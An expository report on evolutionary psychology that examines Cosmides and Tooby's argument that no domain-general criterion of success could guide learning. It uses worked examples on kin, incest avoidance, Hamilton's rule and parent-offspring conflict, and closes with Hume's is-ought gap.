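# Why evolutionary psychologists hold that learning has no domain-general criterion of success

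## Learning, fitness and adaptive problems

Evolutionary psychology is the study of the human mind as a product of evolution. The name covers several kinds of research but often refers to one school, which holds that the mind is a collection of specialised mechanisms. Each evolved because it helped human ancestors with a recurring problem, such as finding food, choosing a mate or telling relatives from strangers. The school's founders, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, support this view partly with an argument about learning. An animal that learns from its successes and failures needs a standard for telling them apart. They argue that no single standard, applied to everything an animal does, could have taught human ancestors to behave in ways that left surviving descendants.

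Tooby came to the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1990 and worked there with his wife, Cosmides, until his death in November 2023. The two founded and directed its Center for Evolutionary Psychology (UC Santa Barbara, 2023). The anthropologist Donald Symons, a third figure in this school of thought, was at Santa Barbara before them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, their approach won wide attention in 1992 with *The Adapted Mind*, which Cosmides and Tooby edited with Jerome Barkow. *Origins of domain specificity* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994), published two years later, sets out the argument about learning in about a page, using terms from both biology and learning theory.

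### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection starts with organisms producing offspring that resemble them but are not perfect copies. Tooby and Cosmides (1992) explain in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that most accidental changes to a working body make it work worse, but occasionally a change leads its carriers to leave more offspring on average. The offspring inherit the change, so it becomes more common with each generation until the new design has replaced the old. Harmful changes die out because their carriers leave fewer offspring.

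A small reproductive advantage is enough for a rare variant to become common. If one individual in ten thousand carries a variant that leaves 1 per cent more copies of itself per generation than the alternative, then, chance aside, the variant will outnumber the alternative by about two to one after a thousand generations, because 1.01 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 21,000.

Chance can spread a useless mutation through a species, but it does not assemble parts that work together. The eye has a transparent cornea, a lens that changes shape, and a light-sensitive retina at the distance where the lens focuses an image. Tooby and Cosmides regard selection as the only known process that could have accumulated so many matching improvements, and they expect the same kind of engineering in the mind.

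Natural selection has no goal. Apart from chance, whether a design persists depends only on how it affects its own spread. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of sexual jealousy, which may not make the jealous person happier or benefit society, but neither fact bears on why the mechanisms behind it became part of human psychology. The effects that matter are also past ones, mostly from the long period when all humans were hunter-gatherers. Biologists therefore distinguish an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, from an adaptive trait, which helps its bearer reproduce now. A strong appetite for fat is plausibly an adaptation, but it may no longer be adaptive in a city full of fast food.

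A design's fitness is its contribution to its own spread. A design can spread through its carrier's children, and also through the carrier's other relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry the same design because they share ancestors. A design that makes a woman help her sister raise children can therefore spread even if she has somewhat fewer children herself. Worker honey bees are an extreme case, since they leave reproduction to their mother. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness, a measure that covers both routes, and worked out how much help to relatives a design can produce and still spread. "Fitness" here means inclusive fitness.

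This does not mean that organisms aim at fitness. Tooby and Cosmides call them "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs because she wants salty eggs. Asking how she is increasing her fitness would be a mistake. The better question is whether humans have an evolved preference for salt, and how such a preference would have matched the body's need for salt and the availability of salt in the conditions where the preference evolved.

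### Adaptive problems and domains

To leave descendants, a person must not only mate but also survive childhood, eat, avoid poisons, keep allies and raise children. Cosmides and Tooby therefore define an adaptive problem broadly, as "an evolutionarily recurrent problem whose solution promoted reproduction", however indirectly. Avoiding snakes, learning a language and reading an angry face all qualify. Chess does not qualify, even though people can play it, because skill at chess would not have helped a hunter-gatherer, so no part of the mind is likely to have evolved for it.

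The word "recurrent" matters in this definition because selection is slow. A hardship that lasts two or three generations may make some variants more common, but the change tends to reverse when the hardship ends. Selection can build a complicated mechanism only in response to conditions that persist or return over a great many generations.

In *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, the philosopher Wheeler and the psychologist Atkinson found at least five meanings of "domain" in a single description that its proponents had thought uncontroversial. The word could refer to the information that a mental mechanism takes in, the mechanism itself, what it passes on to other mechanisms, the resulting behaviour, or the problem that all of this serves to solve. They chose the last meaning, defining a domain as an adaptive problem or a set of suitably related adaptive problems. Some domains have nothing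 to do with the mind. Extreme cold, for example, is an adaptive problem that polar bears solved with thick fur. A domain is psychological when solving the problem requires processing information, as choosing a mate does.

A mechanism dedicated to one domain is domain-specific, and a mechanism that could help with any adaptive problem is fully domain-general. Wheeler and Atkinson treat these as the ends of a scale and think it usually makes more sense to compare mechanisms than to classify them as one or the other. A desktop computer, for example, is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. The fully general end of the scale may well be empty. Symons argued that a general problem solver cannot exist because there is no such thing as a general problem, just as no one kitchen device could broil, freeze and chop. Wheeler and Atkinson accept this, but by "general-purpose"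 they mean only that a mechanism works in a large number of domains, and such a mechanism is still conceivable.

The term "domain-general" is also ambiguous in a way that causes trouble later in the argument. The same reasoning procedure might use innate facts about snakes on one occasion and about kin on another. Cosmides and Tooby would not call this a domain-general system, since they define such a system as one that lacks both special knowledge and special procedures. Wheeler and Atkinson consider the procedure general whatever knowledge it uses, and they think that many supporters and critics of evolutionary psychology have talked past each other because they didn't make such distinctions.

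It is also unclear how to count domains. A crab's shell protects it from predators that cut with pincers and from predators that crush. The shell is a fairly general solution if each kind of attack counts as a separate problem, but a specialised one if "attack by predators" counts as a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson find no reason to prefer either description, and conclude that a mechanism counts as specific or general only relative to a chosen level of description. This makes it hard to argue from the number of domains to the number of standards a learner must have, because the number of domains depends partly on the level of description chosen.

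### Why a learner needs a score

Learning changes what an animal or a machine does. For the change to be an improvement, something has to mark some results as better than others. In trial-and-error learning that something is a reward. Take a rat in a cage with two levers, where the left lever delivers a food pellet on eight presses out of ten and the right lever on two out of ten. A simple and widely used model of such learning gives the rat a running estimate of what each lever is worth. After every press the estimate moves a small part of the way, say a tenth, towards what the press delivered:

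new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

A pellet counts as 1 and an empty tray as 0, and the estimate for the left lever starts at 0. One pellet raises it to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and an empty tray then lowers it to 0.171. After many presses, the estimates stay near 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, so a rat that favours the lever with the higher estimate will mostly press the left one.

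The formula does not explain why a pellet counts as 1. If the levers delivered steel balls, the rat could press just as often but would learn no preference, because steel balls are worth nothing to it. A pellet has value because the rat is already built to treat food as a good result when it enters the cage. The rat can learn new values from this one, and may come to like a light that regularly comes on before the food, but it could not have learned the first value this way.

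Many computer programs learn by reducing a loss instead of collecting rewards. The loss is a number that measures how far the program's answers are from the right ones. Suppose a program estimates the height of trees by multiplying the girth of their trunks by some number, which starts at 8. For a tree with a girth of 2 metres, it gives a height of 16 metres. The tree is actually 20 metres tall, so the estimate is off by 4 metres. If the loss is the square of this error, it is 16. Raising the multiplier to 9 brings the estimate to 18 metres and the loss down to 4. The training procedure makes small changes like this over thousands of trees and stops when no further change lowers the average loss.

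Here too, the standard for judging the estimates comes from outside the data. A forester who fears that a falling tree will hit a house might count an underestimate of its height as ten times worse than an overestimate. The same procedure, run on the same trees, would then produce a larger multiplier. Which of the two programs has learned better depends on what the estimates are for, so it can't be determined from measurements of the trees alone.

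A reward and a loss are both criteria of success, standards by which a learner scores one outcome as better than another. Cosmides and Tooby write that trial-and-error learning "requires some definition of error", and few of their critics would dispute this. The two sides disagree about how many such standards a human being needs, and how much of the mind evolution had to build in to supply them.

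### The dispute over the blank slate

Cosmides and Tooby were arguing against a modern form of the idea that the mind is a blank slate at birth. On this view, evolution gave humans a few learning processes with no content of their own, and these same processes build the whole adult mind, from a native language to a fear of spiders and an aversion to incest. Tooby and Cosmides call this the Standard Social Science Model and reconstruct the reasoning that made it attractive. Infants are much the same everywhere, whereas adults differ profoundly between societies, and what is constant cannot explain what varies. Infants also lack nearly every adult ability, so they must get those abilities from the people around them. On this reasoning, human nature contributes only a capacity to learn.

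Tooby and Cosmides accept that infants everywhere share one basic design, but they reject the conclusion the model draws from it. A trait that is missing at birth need not be learned, since babies are born without teeth and grow them later. One design can also produce different results in different surroundings, as when the same capacity for language leads a child in one place to speak English and a child in another to speak Kikuyu.

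It is unclear how many people ever held the view in its pure form. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whom Tooby and Cosmides treat as one of its main representatives, dismissed the blank slate as a straw man, and they admit that their sketch flattens real differences among hundreds of scholars. In Symons's more careful description, anyone who thinks the matter through accepts that learning requires some evolved machinery, and people disagree about how general that machinery is, which is a matter of degree. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner proposed conditioning processes that apply to every situation, while the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed mechanisms specifically for language.

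Psychologists in the general-learning tradition also allowed for hunger, thirst and sexual motivation. They used these drives to explain why some results are rewarding, but kept the list short and the learning process content-free. So Cosmides and Tooby have to refute the view that a few built-in standards of success and a powerful general learner are enough, which is a more serious challenge than the idea of a learner with no standard at all.

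Animal experiments had already cast doubt on the idea that one process learns everything equally well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1966 work by John Garcia and Robert Koelling in which rats that felt sick after eating a food later avoided it, but could not learn to connect the sickness with a sound or a light. This is good evidence that rats are built to link some things more readily than others. It is weaker evidence about standards of success, because sickness was the bad result in both cases and only the cue differed, so a defender of general standards could accept the finding with little change to their view.

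Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have guided its owner towards fitness, though they allow for general mechanisms as long as specialised ones surround them. They give three reasons. First, what counts as success differs from domain to domain, so no general criterion of success tracks fitness. Second, the effects of actions on fitness emerge over many generations, so no individual can observe them. Third, a system with no built-in guidance would face combinatorial explosion, with more alternatives than it could ever consider. Their argument does not require evolutionary psychology to provide a foundation for every explanation of human behaviour, which many social scientists strongly doubt it can do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* notes. This report concerns the first reason.

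## The argument that error means something different in each domain

Cosmides and Tooby give their first reason a single paragraph in the 1994 chapter, and examples take up most of it. The reasoning that connects the examples has five steps:

1. To learn what to do, a learner needs a criterion of success and failure.
2. To learn adaptive behaviour, it needs a criterion that correlates with fitness.
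3. Fit behaviour in one domain differs markedly from fit behaviour in another.
4. So no domain-independent criterion of success correlates with fitness.
5. So the mind must contain as many domain-specific mechanisms as there are domains with incommensurate definitions of success.

The second step is that a learner's criterion has to favour the outcomes that helped ancestors leave descendants. Cosmides and Tooby do not spell this out, but it follows from a ground rule they set earlier. Any proposed design for the human mind must have been able to produce at least minimally adaptive behaviour in ancestral conditions, because humans are here today. A child who scored every outcome by the number of pebbles it yielded would have a criterion and could learn a great deal about finding pebbles, but would still starve.

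The philosopher Richard Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, restates the argument and identifies a further assumption. A creature can avoid disastrous errors either by knowing from birth how to behave in different situations or by learning. Cosmides and Tooby assume that a domain-general mechanism has no such inborn knowledge and so must learn everything. The lack of a criterion is fatal only if this is true. Samuels rejects the assumption, and his objection applies to the last step, which infers many mechanisms from many standards. The fourth step has a separate problem, because fit behaviour could vary greatly and still meet a single criterion.

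### Three versions of the claim

Cosmides and Tooby made the argument three times in seven years, changing the wording in ways that affect whether it works. *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987) begins with a candidate for a fully general rule, "Do that which maximizes your inclusive fitness", and compares it to the biblical commandment to love one's neighbour as oneself. Someone who accepts the commandment still does not know who should pay whom when a neighbour's ox falls into their pit. The Talmud, a compilation of Jewish law and commentary, explains what the general commandments require in particular situations. Cosmides and Tooby think psychological mechanisms must be specific in the same way.

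The comparison with religious law supports the evolutionary psychologists' argument less than they want. The rulings on oxen and pits are many and varied, but on this account they all serve the same two commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour. A believer needs the detailed rulings because the general rule is hard to apply, so the need for them does not show that there is no general rule.

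In the same chapter, Cosmides and Tooby explain that a general rule would be usable only if there were "some observable environmental variable" against which a learner could measure actions from every domain. They suggest one, the number of grandchildren a person has by the end of life, and accept for the sake of argument that it measures fitness adequately. They reject it as a guide to action, chiefly because nobody can wait two generations to find out whether today's choice was right. They conclude that "there is no domain-independent variable for signaling error", and that some innate mechanisms must therefore be domain-specific.

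Five years later, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that there is "no useable general cue or criterion for success or failure" that applies across domains. Good performance in judging distance, they argue, is completely different from good performance in avoiding incest, regulating the immune system or eating. They concede that success in all these tasks can be defined by whether an act promotes fitness, but argue that an individual cannot use this as a criterion because an individual cannot observe it.

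The 1994 version omits "observable" and "useable" and denies that any "domain-independent criterion of success or failure" correlates with fitness. Taken literally, this is false, because fitness is itself such a criterion and correlates perfectly with itself. But the passage is a summary that refers readers to the two earlier works for details, and the reason the chapter gives next is about what individuals can observe, so it makes sense to restore the missing qualifications. The argument then becomes a different one, which depends less on the variety of errors.

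Cosmides and Tooby's conclusion became stronger as they dropped the qualifications from their premise. In 1987 they concluded that some innate mechanisms are domain-specific. In 1992 they concluded that there are at least as many specialised adaptations as there are recurrent tasks with different criteria for success, and their 1994 conclusion also ties the number of mechanisms to the number of domains. The word "incommensurate" helps to make this look like a short step. Two things are ordinarily incommensurate when they have no common measure, but Cosmides and Tooby also use the word for problems that the same mechanism cannot solve. The final step is true by definition in that second sense, but it needs an argument in the ordinary one.

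### Kin, cheats, lions and mates

Cosmides and Tooby's main example concerns relatives. They imagine a hunter-gatherer who has only a general learning mechanism and has somehow worked out that sex is necessary for having children. A design that made this person have sex at every opportunity would soon die out, they argue, because there are many kinds of sexual error, and incest alone carries large fitness costs. Even if the person somehow learned to avoid sex with relatives, they would still have to work out how far to extend the lesson. Someone who took it to mean "avoid relatives" would also stop helping them, and would lose fitness that way.

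The 1987 chapter adds that relatives should be among the first people a person in need asks for help, and that someone with a contagious disease should take particular care to stay away from them. A person should therefore avoid a brother as a sexual partner, help him when he is in trouble, ask him for help when in trouble themselves, and stay away from him when they have a contagious disease.

This is good evidence that a fact such as "he is my brother" has no fixed value for behaviour, but not that the four situations lack a common standard. Cosmides and Tooby themselves sort the answers into right and wrong by a single test, their effect on fitness. They say that avoiding sex with kin has "positive fitness consequences" and that avoiding helping kin has negative ones. Without that test, they could not say that the person who avoids all relatives has made a mistake.

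The argument also leaves unclear how finely to divide criteria of success. Cosmides and Tooby call incest "only a single kind of sexual error". Courting someone too young to have children would be another, and courting someone with a violent and jealous partner might be a third. If every difference between wrong acts meant a different criterion, the sexual domain would need several criteria, and each of those could probably be divided again. If one criterion can cover all the kinds of sexual error, a difference between wrong acts does not establish a difference between criteria, and the contrast between sex and helping needs other support.

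In a cooperative exchange, the error is being cheated, which Cosmides and Tooby define as bearing a cost without receiving the benefit to which that cost entitles you. A mother who feeds her baby also bears a cost and receives nothing in return, but nobody has cheated her, and a mother who stopped feeding her baby for this reason would leave few descendants. A learner that used the plausible criterion of judging every interaction by what it got back would do well with trading partners and terribly with its own children.

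The lion example supports the argument much less. When a lion is looking for lunch, the error is "offering yourself as an appetizer". This act is specific to lions, but it is an error for the same reason as stepping off a cliff or putting a hand in a fire, which is that it leads to injury. That standard is about as general as a standard can be. The example does show that someone learning by trial and error may not survive the first error. But that would be true even if the learner had a perfect criterion of success, so it belongs to a different argument.

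Shortly before stating the argument, Cosmides and Tooby write that a woman who used her taste preferences in food to choose a mate "would choose a very strange mate indeed". Tooby and Cosmides had made the same point in 1992, when they observed that the factors that make a food nutritious differ from those that make someone a good mate or a savannah a good place to live.

In *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, the philosopher David Buller argues that the mate example confuses the solution to a problem with the mechanism that produces it. Suppose a girl learns by imitation. She sees her parents pick plump, juicy peaches and does the same. When she later chooses a mate, she watches how other women choose men and copies them. The same general mechanism has given her one standard for peaches and a different one for men.

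Buller's reply is a good answer to the claim that different standards must come from different mechanisms, but it does not show where the standards come from. The girl's parents had to prefer good peaches to rotten ones before she could learn anything useful from them, and if they also learned their preference by imitation, the same question applies to the grandparents. Cosmides and Tooby made this point in 1987: "If the blind lead the blind, there is no advantage in imitation." Buller says that he is not defending imitation as an account of how people choose mates, only illustrating what a general mechanism could do. So his reply does not remove the need for a criterion, and the taste example supports only the modest claim that sweetness is a useful sign of a good fruit but not of a good husband.

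### Four meanings of "no general criterion"

The examples and the three wordings run together several claims that someone might make by saying that there is no domain-general criterion of success:

- Nothing at all measures success in every domain.
- No single cue that a learner can observe is a reliable sign of success in every domain.
- A general measure exists, but no individual can apply it within a lifetime.
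- No single mechanism could apply all the standards that the different domains require.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. No single sign tracks health in every patient, since someone can have a normal temperature and a broken leg, or a normal heartbeat and a tumour. Health can still exist without such a sign, and the signs do not each need their own doctor, because one doctor can take a temperature, listen to a heart and order a scan.

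Different kinds of evidence also bear on each claim. Whether anything measures success in every domain is a question about evolutionary theory. Whether one cue is a reliable sign everywhere depends on the conditions in which human ancestors lived. Whether anyone could apply a general measure depends on what happens soon enough for a person to notice. The fourth claim, about mechanisms, concerns how minds work. The 1994 premise, read literally, is the first claim, and the conclusion is the fourth. The qualifications in the 1987 and 1992 versions point to the second and third.

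### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to see which of these claims the example of relatives supports. Suppose that a person has four kinds of opportunity, which arise equally often, and can either take each one or leave it. Leaving it scores 0. Taking it changes the person's fitness by the following amounts:

| | With a relative | With a non-relative |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex** | −4 | +2 |
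| **Help** | +1 | −1 |

The two figures for help follow from Hamilton's work on relatives. A design for helping can spread if the helper's loss is less than the recipient's gain multiplied by their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and zero for strangers. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, helping a full sister is worth ½ × 4 − 1 = +1, while helping a stranger who never returns the favour is worth 0 × 4 − 1 = −1.

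A person who follows the rule "approach relatives" will have sex with relatives and help them, which scores −4 + 1 = −3 over those two cases. A person who also takes the act into account will help relatives but not have sex with them, which scores +1. Over all four cases, the second person can score +3 by having sex only with non-relatives and helping only relatives. No rule based only on who the other person is, or only on the act, scores more than +1.

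A learner also could not solve the problem by adding up fixed points for each feature. Suppose it gives *k* points for a relative, *s* points for sex and *c* points for any dealing, and goes ahead when the total is above zero. Sex with a relative scores *k* + *s* + *c*, and helping a non-relative scores *c*. Both should be negative, so their sum, *k* + *s* + 2*c*, must be negative. Sex with a non-relative scores *s* + *c*, and helping a relative scores *k* + *c*. Both should be positive, but their sum is also *k* + *s* + 2*c*, which no choice of points can make both negative and positive. The value of dealing with a relative therefore depends on the kind of dealing, which is Cosmides and Tooby's point.

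So the table supports the claim that no single cue is a reliable sign of success in every domain, at least for its two cues. It is equally clear evidence against the claim that nothing measures success in every domain, because all four numbers are on one scale. If the −4 for incest and the +1 for helping a sister were not amounts of the same thing, adding them would make no sense, and there would be no reason to think that −3 was worse than +1.

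The table suggests that the 1994 wording is too strong in another way. Suppose that chances to help relatives come up ten times as often as chances to have sex with them. "Approach relatives" now scores 10 − 4 = +6 over the cases that involve relatives, so even this crude rule correlates with fitness. A rule that also takes the act into account would score +10, and we would expect it to replace the cruder rule if both were present in a population. Cosmides and Tooby say elsewhere in the 1987 chapter that a trait need only be beneficial on balance for selection to favour it. By that standard, a crude general cue may be enough to sustain a lineage until a better one evolves. This is a reason to expect evolution to favour finer cues, but it doesn't establish their claim that a mind with only general mechanisms is impossible in principle.

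If a general learner could observe the numbers in the table, it could learn from them with the same formula that described the rat and its levers. If the estimates for all four acts start at 0, then after one experience of each they are −0.4 for sex with a relative, +0.2 for sex with a non-relative, +0.1 for helping a relative and −0.1 for helping a non-relative. All four signs are correct, so a learner that avoided acts with negative estimates would behave adaptively from then on. It would have used one formula and one kind of reward for both sex and helping.

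This learner still has a good deal built in. For instance, it can tell relatives from other people, and Cosmides and Tooby doubt that a general system would ever find that distinction among the endless ways of grouping people. They may be right, but their doubt is about how a learner classifies situations, whereas the argument about error was supposed to show that the learner could not score them. A learner that received these scores would not need a separate definition of error for each domain.

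### Different businesses, one measure of profit

It is a mistake to infer from varied behaviour that there is no common criterion of success, because different means can serve the same end. Suppose a company owns a bakery and a car park. The baker wants empty shelves at closing time because unsold bread is a loss, while the car park's manager doesn't want empty spaces at midday because they earn nothing. Emptiness is a sign of success in one business and of failure in the other, much as kinship is a reason to help someone and a reason not to sleep with them. A manager who applied the bakery's rule to the car park would ruin it, even though both businesses aim to make a profit.

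A company that owns a bakery and a car park judges both by profit, even though the businesses are different. If another £10,000 would earn £1,200 a year in the bakery and £500 in the car park, the owner should spend it on the bakery. The owner can make this comparison only because success in the two businesses has a common measure.

People face the same kind of choice, as Cosmides and Tooby recognise. Their list of the tasks for which humans have adaptations includes "allocating effort between activities", and Tooby and Cosmides also mention making effective trade-offs among foraging, friendship, helping relatives and other activities. Time spent gathering food can't be spent looking after a child. Without a common measure of success in feeding oneself and raising children, no division of the day could be better than another, and there would be no adaptive problem to solve. Hamilton's rule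 also requires a common measure, because it weighs a loss to one person against a benefit to another, so the biology on which the argument depends assumes that such a measure exists.

Symons's remark that "there is no such thing as a general problem" does not fill the gap, because different problems can share a criterion of success, just as a bakery and a car park can both be judged by their profit. Symons also compared a general-purpose mind to a general-purpose organ that would pump blood, digest food and nourish an embryo. The comparison makes it hard to believe in one method that does everything. But although a heart and a stomach do different jobs, natural selection favoured improvements to either one according to how far they helped the design to spread.

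Cosmides and Tooby have a good answer to this, which is that natural selection can use fitness as a measure but a learner cannot. The owner of the bakery can learn from profit because an accountant reports it every year. Suppose nobody could calculate the profit on a batch of bread until sixty years after the sale. Profit would still separate good decisions from bad ones, but no baker could learn from it. Bakers would have to rely on something they could see on the day, such as the number of loaves left over, which would help them only if they were lucky or somebody had already worked out how leftover loaves relate to profit.

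With the qualifications of 1987 and 1992 included, the argument is that one standard, fitness, applied to everything human ancestors did, but Tooby and Cosmides say that an act's contribution to it is "inherently unobservable by the individual". Sex, helping and trade differ in ways that make it unlikely that any one simple cue could have served as a substitute for fitness. These differences don't rule out a general learner by themselves. Whether one can be ruled out depends on how much a person could learn, within one lifetime, about an action's effects on fitness.

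## Why one lifetime cannot reveal what promotes fitness

Cosmides and Tooby's second reason for rejecting a purely general learner is that a person could learn very little about what promotes fitness. The effects of behaviour on fitness, they argue, depend on statistical relationships that emerge over many generations. A general learner knows only what it can work out from what it perceives, and one person doesn't perceive enough to detect those relationships. They point out that a person can be wary of snakes without ever having been bitten, and can find the idea of sex with a sibling distasteful without first collecting statistics on the health of inbred children.

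In the heading of the passage, Cosmides and Tooby claim that no individual can observe the relationships between behaviour and fitness. In the text below it, they write only that these are "often not observable", and they allow that ordinary learning may pick up some of them. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the obstacles to observing these relationships are each serious in some parts of life and minor in others. Fitness effects arrive late, one life is a small sample, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and relatives push for behaviour that suits them.

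### Late results from a small sample

Fitness depends on later generations, so an act's full effect on it appears long after the act. A woman who makes ten choices a day that affect her fitness, from age 20 to age 60, makes about 146,000 such choices. Even if her number of grandchildren measures her fitness well, she has only that one number to learn from. The rat in the cage gets a pellet or nothing after every press, so it can adjust its estimate for that lever. The woman can't tell which of her choices to credit for a large family, and she is too old to make most of them again.

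A learner could avoid most of the delay by using earlier signs of fitness. A child who dies young will have no children, and the mother learns of the death decades before she could count her grandchildren. Someone who eats bad meat may feel ill by the evening. But these signs help only a learner that already treats a child's death or an upset stomach as a bad result. The delay is therefore a good argument for some built-in standards of success, although it doesn't show that learners need many of them.

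Even a woman who cares deeply about her children's survival would have trouble learning from experience to avoid incest. In 1987, Cosmides and Tooby imagined a woman who has sex with a relative and loses the pregnancy after a few months. She cannot know whether incest was the cause, because pregnancies fail for many reasons.

Some invented figures show how much evidence she would need. Suppose that 30 per cent of children normally die young, but 45 per cent do if their parents are brother and sister. A researcher looking for this difference would usually set two requirements. A study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none. A standard formula then gives the number of births needed in each group:

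(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 160

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two requirements, the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference between the death rates. If each woman has eight children, 40 women would need their whole reproductive lives to produce the 320 births. Half of the births would have to come from incest, and about 24 more children would die than if everyone had avoided it.

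However, a learner may not need as much confidence as a researcher. Suppose that a woman has four children with her brother and four with another man. At these death rates, there is a 54 per cent chance that she will lose more of her brother's children than of the other man's, and a 21 per cent chance of the reverse. She is therefore more likely to learn the right lesson than the wrong one. But in 46 per cent of cases she would see either no difference or a misleading one, and she would have had all eight children before she could compare the outcomes.

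Large effects are much easier to detect. If a certain mushroom causes vomiting after 80 per cent of meals and other foods do so after 5 per cent, the same formula gives a requirement of only about three meals of each kind, though it is a rough guide for samples this small. A person who survives can learn to avoid the mushroom within a week. The small number of observations in one lifetime is therefore only a minor obstacle to learning about bad food, though it is a serious one to learning about incest.

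### The alternative that nobody sees

To know whether an act was a mistake, a learner has to compare its result with what another act would have brought. A rat can do this by pressing the left lever and then the right, in the same cage and with the same appetite. Cosmides and Tooby pointed out in 1987 that nobody has two parallel lives to compare, one spent eating fruit and the other eating faeces. A person who eats fruit and has many grandchildren still doesn't know whether eating faeces would have led to more.

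The problem is less severe for food than their example suggests. People eat every day, so they can compare what follows different kinds of meals, as the rat does with its levers. The problem is much harder for choices people make only once or twice in their lives. A woman who raises five children with her husband will never find out how many she would have raised with the man she turned down.

A woman could watch others who made a different choice, but they also differ from her in health, luck and family help. Cosmides and Tooby add that watching works only if somebody else takes the risks. Where the risks are large, people who experiment will leave fewer descendants than those who watch them, so experimenters should become rarer.

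### Hamilton's rule and family advice

Parents and siblings could perhaps tell a child what experience does not. Hamilton's rule, which lay behind the figures for help in the earlier table, gives a reason to doubt some of their advice. Under the rule, a design for helping relatives can spread if

relatedness × benefit > cost

The benefit is the increase in the recipient's reproduction, and the cost is the decrease in the helper's. Cosmides and Tooby define relatedness as the probability (one half for full siblings) that the two individuals share the design because they inherited it from a common ancestor.

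Cosmides and Tooby regard the rule as true of any species on any planet, but biologists have argued fiercely about its status. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Birch (2017) finds that both sides are partly right. The most general version covers every case of natural selection, but only because it is close to a tautology. Birch compares it to the observation that whoever gets at least 270 electoral votes becomes US president. This version of the rule helps sort explanations but is little use for making predictions.

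Assigning each individual an inclusive fitness requires a stronger assumption, that the effects of different individuals' behaviour on reproduction simply add up. Birch thinks this is unlikely to be exactly true in real populations, but is approximately true where selection is weak in a particular way. The following example relies on this assumption.

Suppose that a girl can do something for her brother that would reduce her own reproduction by 3 units and increase his by 4. The two have the same parents. Each family member's inclusive fitness includes the brother's gain and the girl's loss, weighted by how closely that person is related to each of them:

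| Inclusive fitness of | Brother's gain | Girl's loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The girl** | ½ × 4 = 2 | 3 | −1 |
| **Their mother** | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | +0.5 |
| **Her brother** | 4 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | +2.5 |

Selection should favour girls who refuse in this situation, mothers who encourage their daughters to agree, and brothers who ask. The girl does best by helping only when she loses less than half of what her brother gains. Her mother does best if the girl helps whenever she loses less than he gains, and her brother does best if she helps whenever half her loss is less than his gain. The biologist Robert Trivers analysed this kind of conflict between parents and children in 1974.

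The girl cannot work out how much to help her brother by observing him, and she cannot tell from what happens afterwards whether she helped too much or too little. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that "there is no one in the situation from whom she could learn". More generally, Tooby and Cosmides reject any theory in which children must learn what is in their interests from people whose interests conflict with theirs.

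This claim is too strong for family advice as a whole. With a benefit of 4, all three family members do best if the girl helps when the cost is below 2 and refuses when it is above 8. They disagree only in between, and on many other subjects they hardly disagree. A mother whose daughter eats a poisonous berry may lose all the grandchildren that the daughter would have given her, so the mother's advice about berries is worth taking. The conflict makes relatives poor teachers of how much to share with them, which is only one part of how to behave.

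### How selection adds up small differences

Natural selection can produce an aversion to incest without anyone discovering that incest is harmful. The invented death rates can show how, if we assume that children copy one of two designs from their parents. Among people with the first design, one birth in ten comes from incest, so on average 68.5 per cent of their children survive. People with the second design avoid incest, and 70 per cent of their children survive. The second design therefore leaves about 2.2 per cent more survivors in each generation.

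If one person in a thousand has the second design at the start, then, chance aside, it will be the more common one after about 320 generations, or 8,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. No woman with eight children could detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points in their survival. But the population includes many thousands of births, and the difference affects every generation. Cosmides and Tooby say that selection "counts up" the results of alternative designs over millions of individuals and thousands of generations.

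A design that spreads this way must rely on something a person can detect. Tooby and Cosmides mention the Westermarck mechanism, a proposed process by which people who grow up together come to feel little sexual interest in each other. A child can tell who else lives in the household, but can't observe that couples who grew up together tend to lose more babies. Selection can build the aversion if that link held for long enough and a suitable variant happened to arise. The person then behaves as if they knew about the link.

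### Value and Hume's gap

In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) offer an argument that would apply even to a learner that faced none of these obstacles. They wanted to avoid a weakness in Chomsky's case for innate knowledge of grammar. Most researchers believe that the speech children hear contains the patterns of grammar, so a sceptic can always hope that somebody will invent a general learner that can extract them, and nobody can prove that a learner will fail until someone has described it.

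Tooby and colleagues therefore looked for something that animals need but that no learner could extract from the world because it isn't there, and they chose value. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume argued that facts about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be. Tooby and colleagues argue similarly that an animal's senses provide no information about how good or bad an outcome is. One animal treats a human infant as something to care for, another as prey, a parasite as a home, and another as an obstacle. Logic, induction and pattern detection can work only on what the senses provide, so the animal's own evolved machinery has to add the value.

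The example of the infant supports this less well than it first seems to. It shows that value depends on the animal as well as the object, but so do some facts, such as whether a plant will nourish a particular animal, and a sufficiently good learner could discover those. The argument needs Hume's further point that an animal could know a plant would nourish it and still have no inclination to eat it.

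This obstacle differs from the earlier ones because a longer life and a larger sample would not remove it. A woman who lived for ten thousand years and kept a complete record of every birth would know exactly how many more children die when their parents are siblings, and which of her possible acts would leave the most descendants. But this knowledge would give her no reason to do anything unless she already preferred some outcomes to others.

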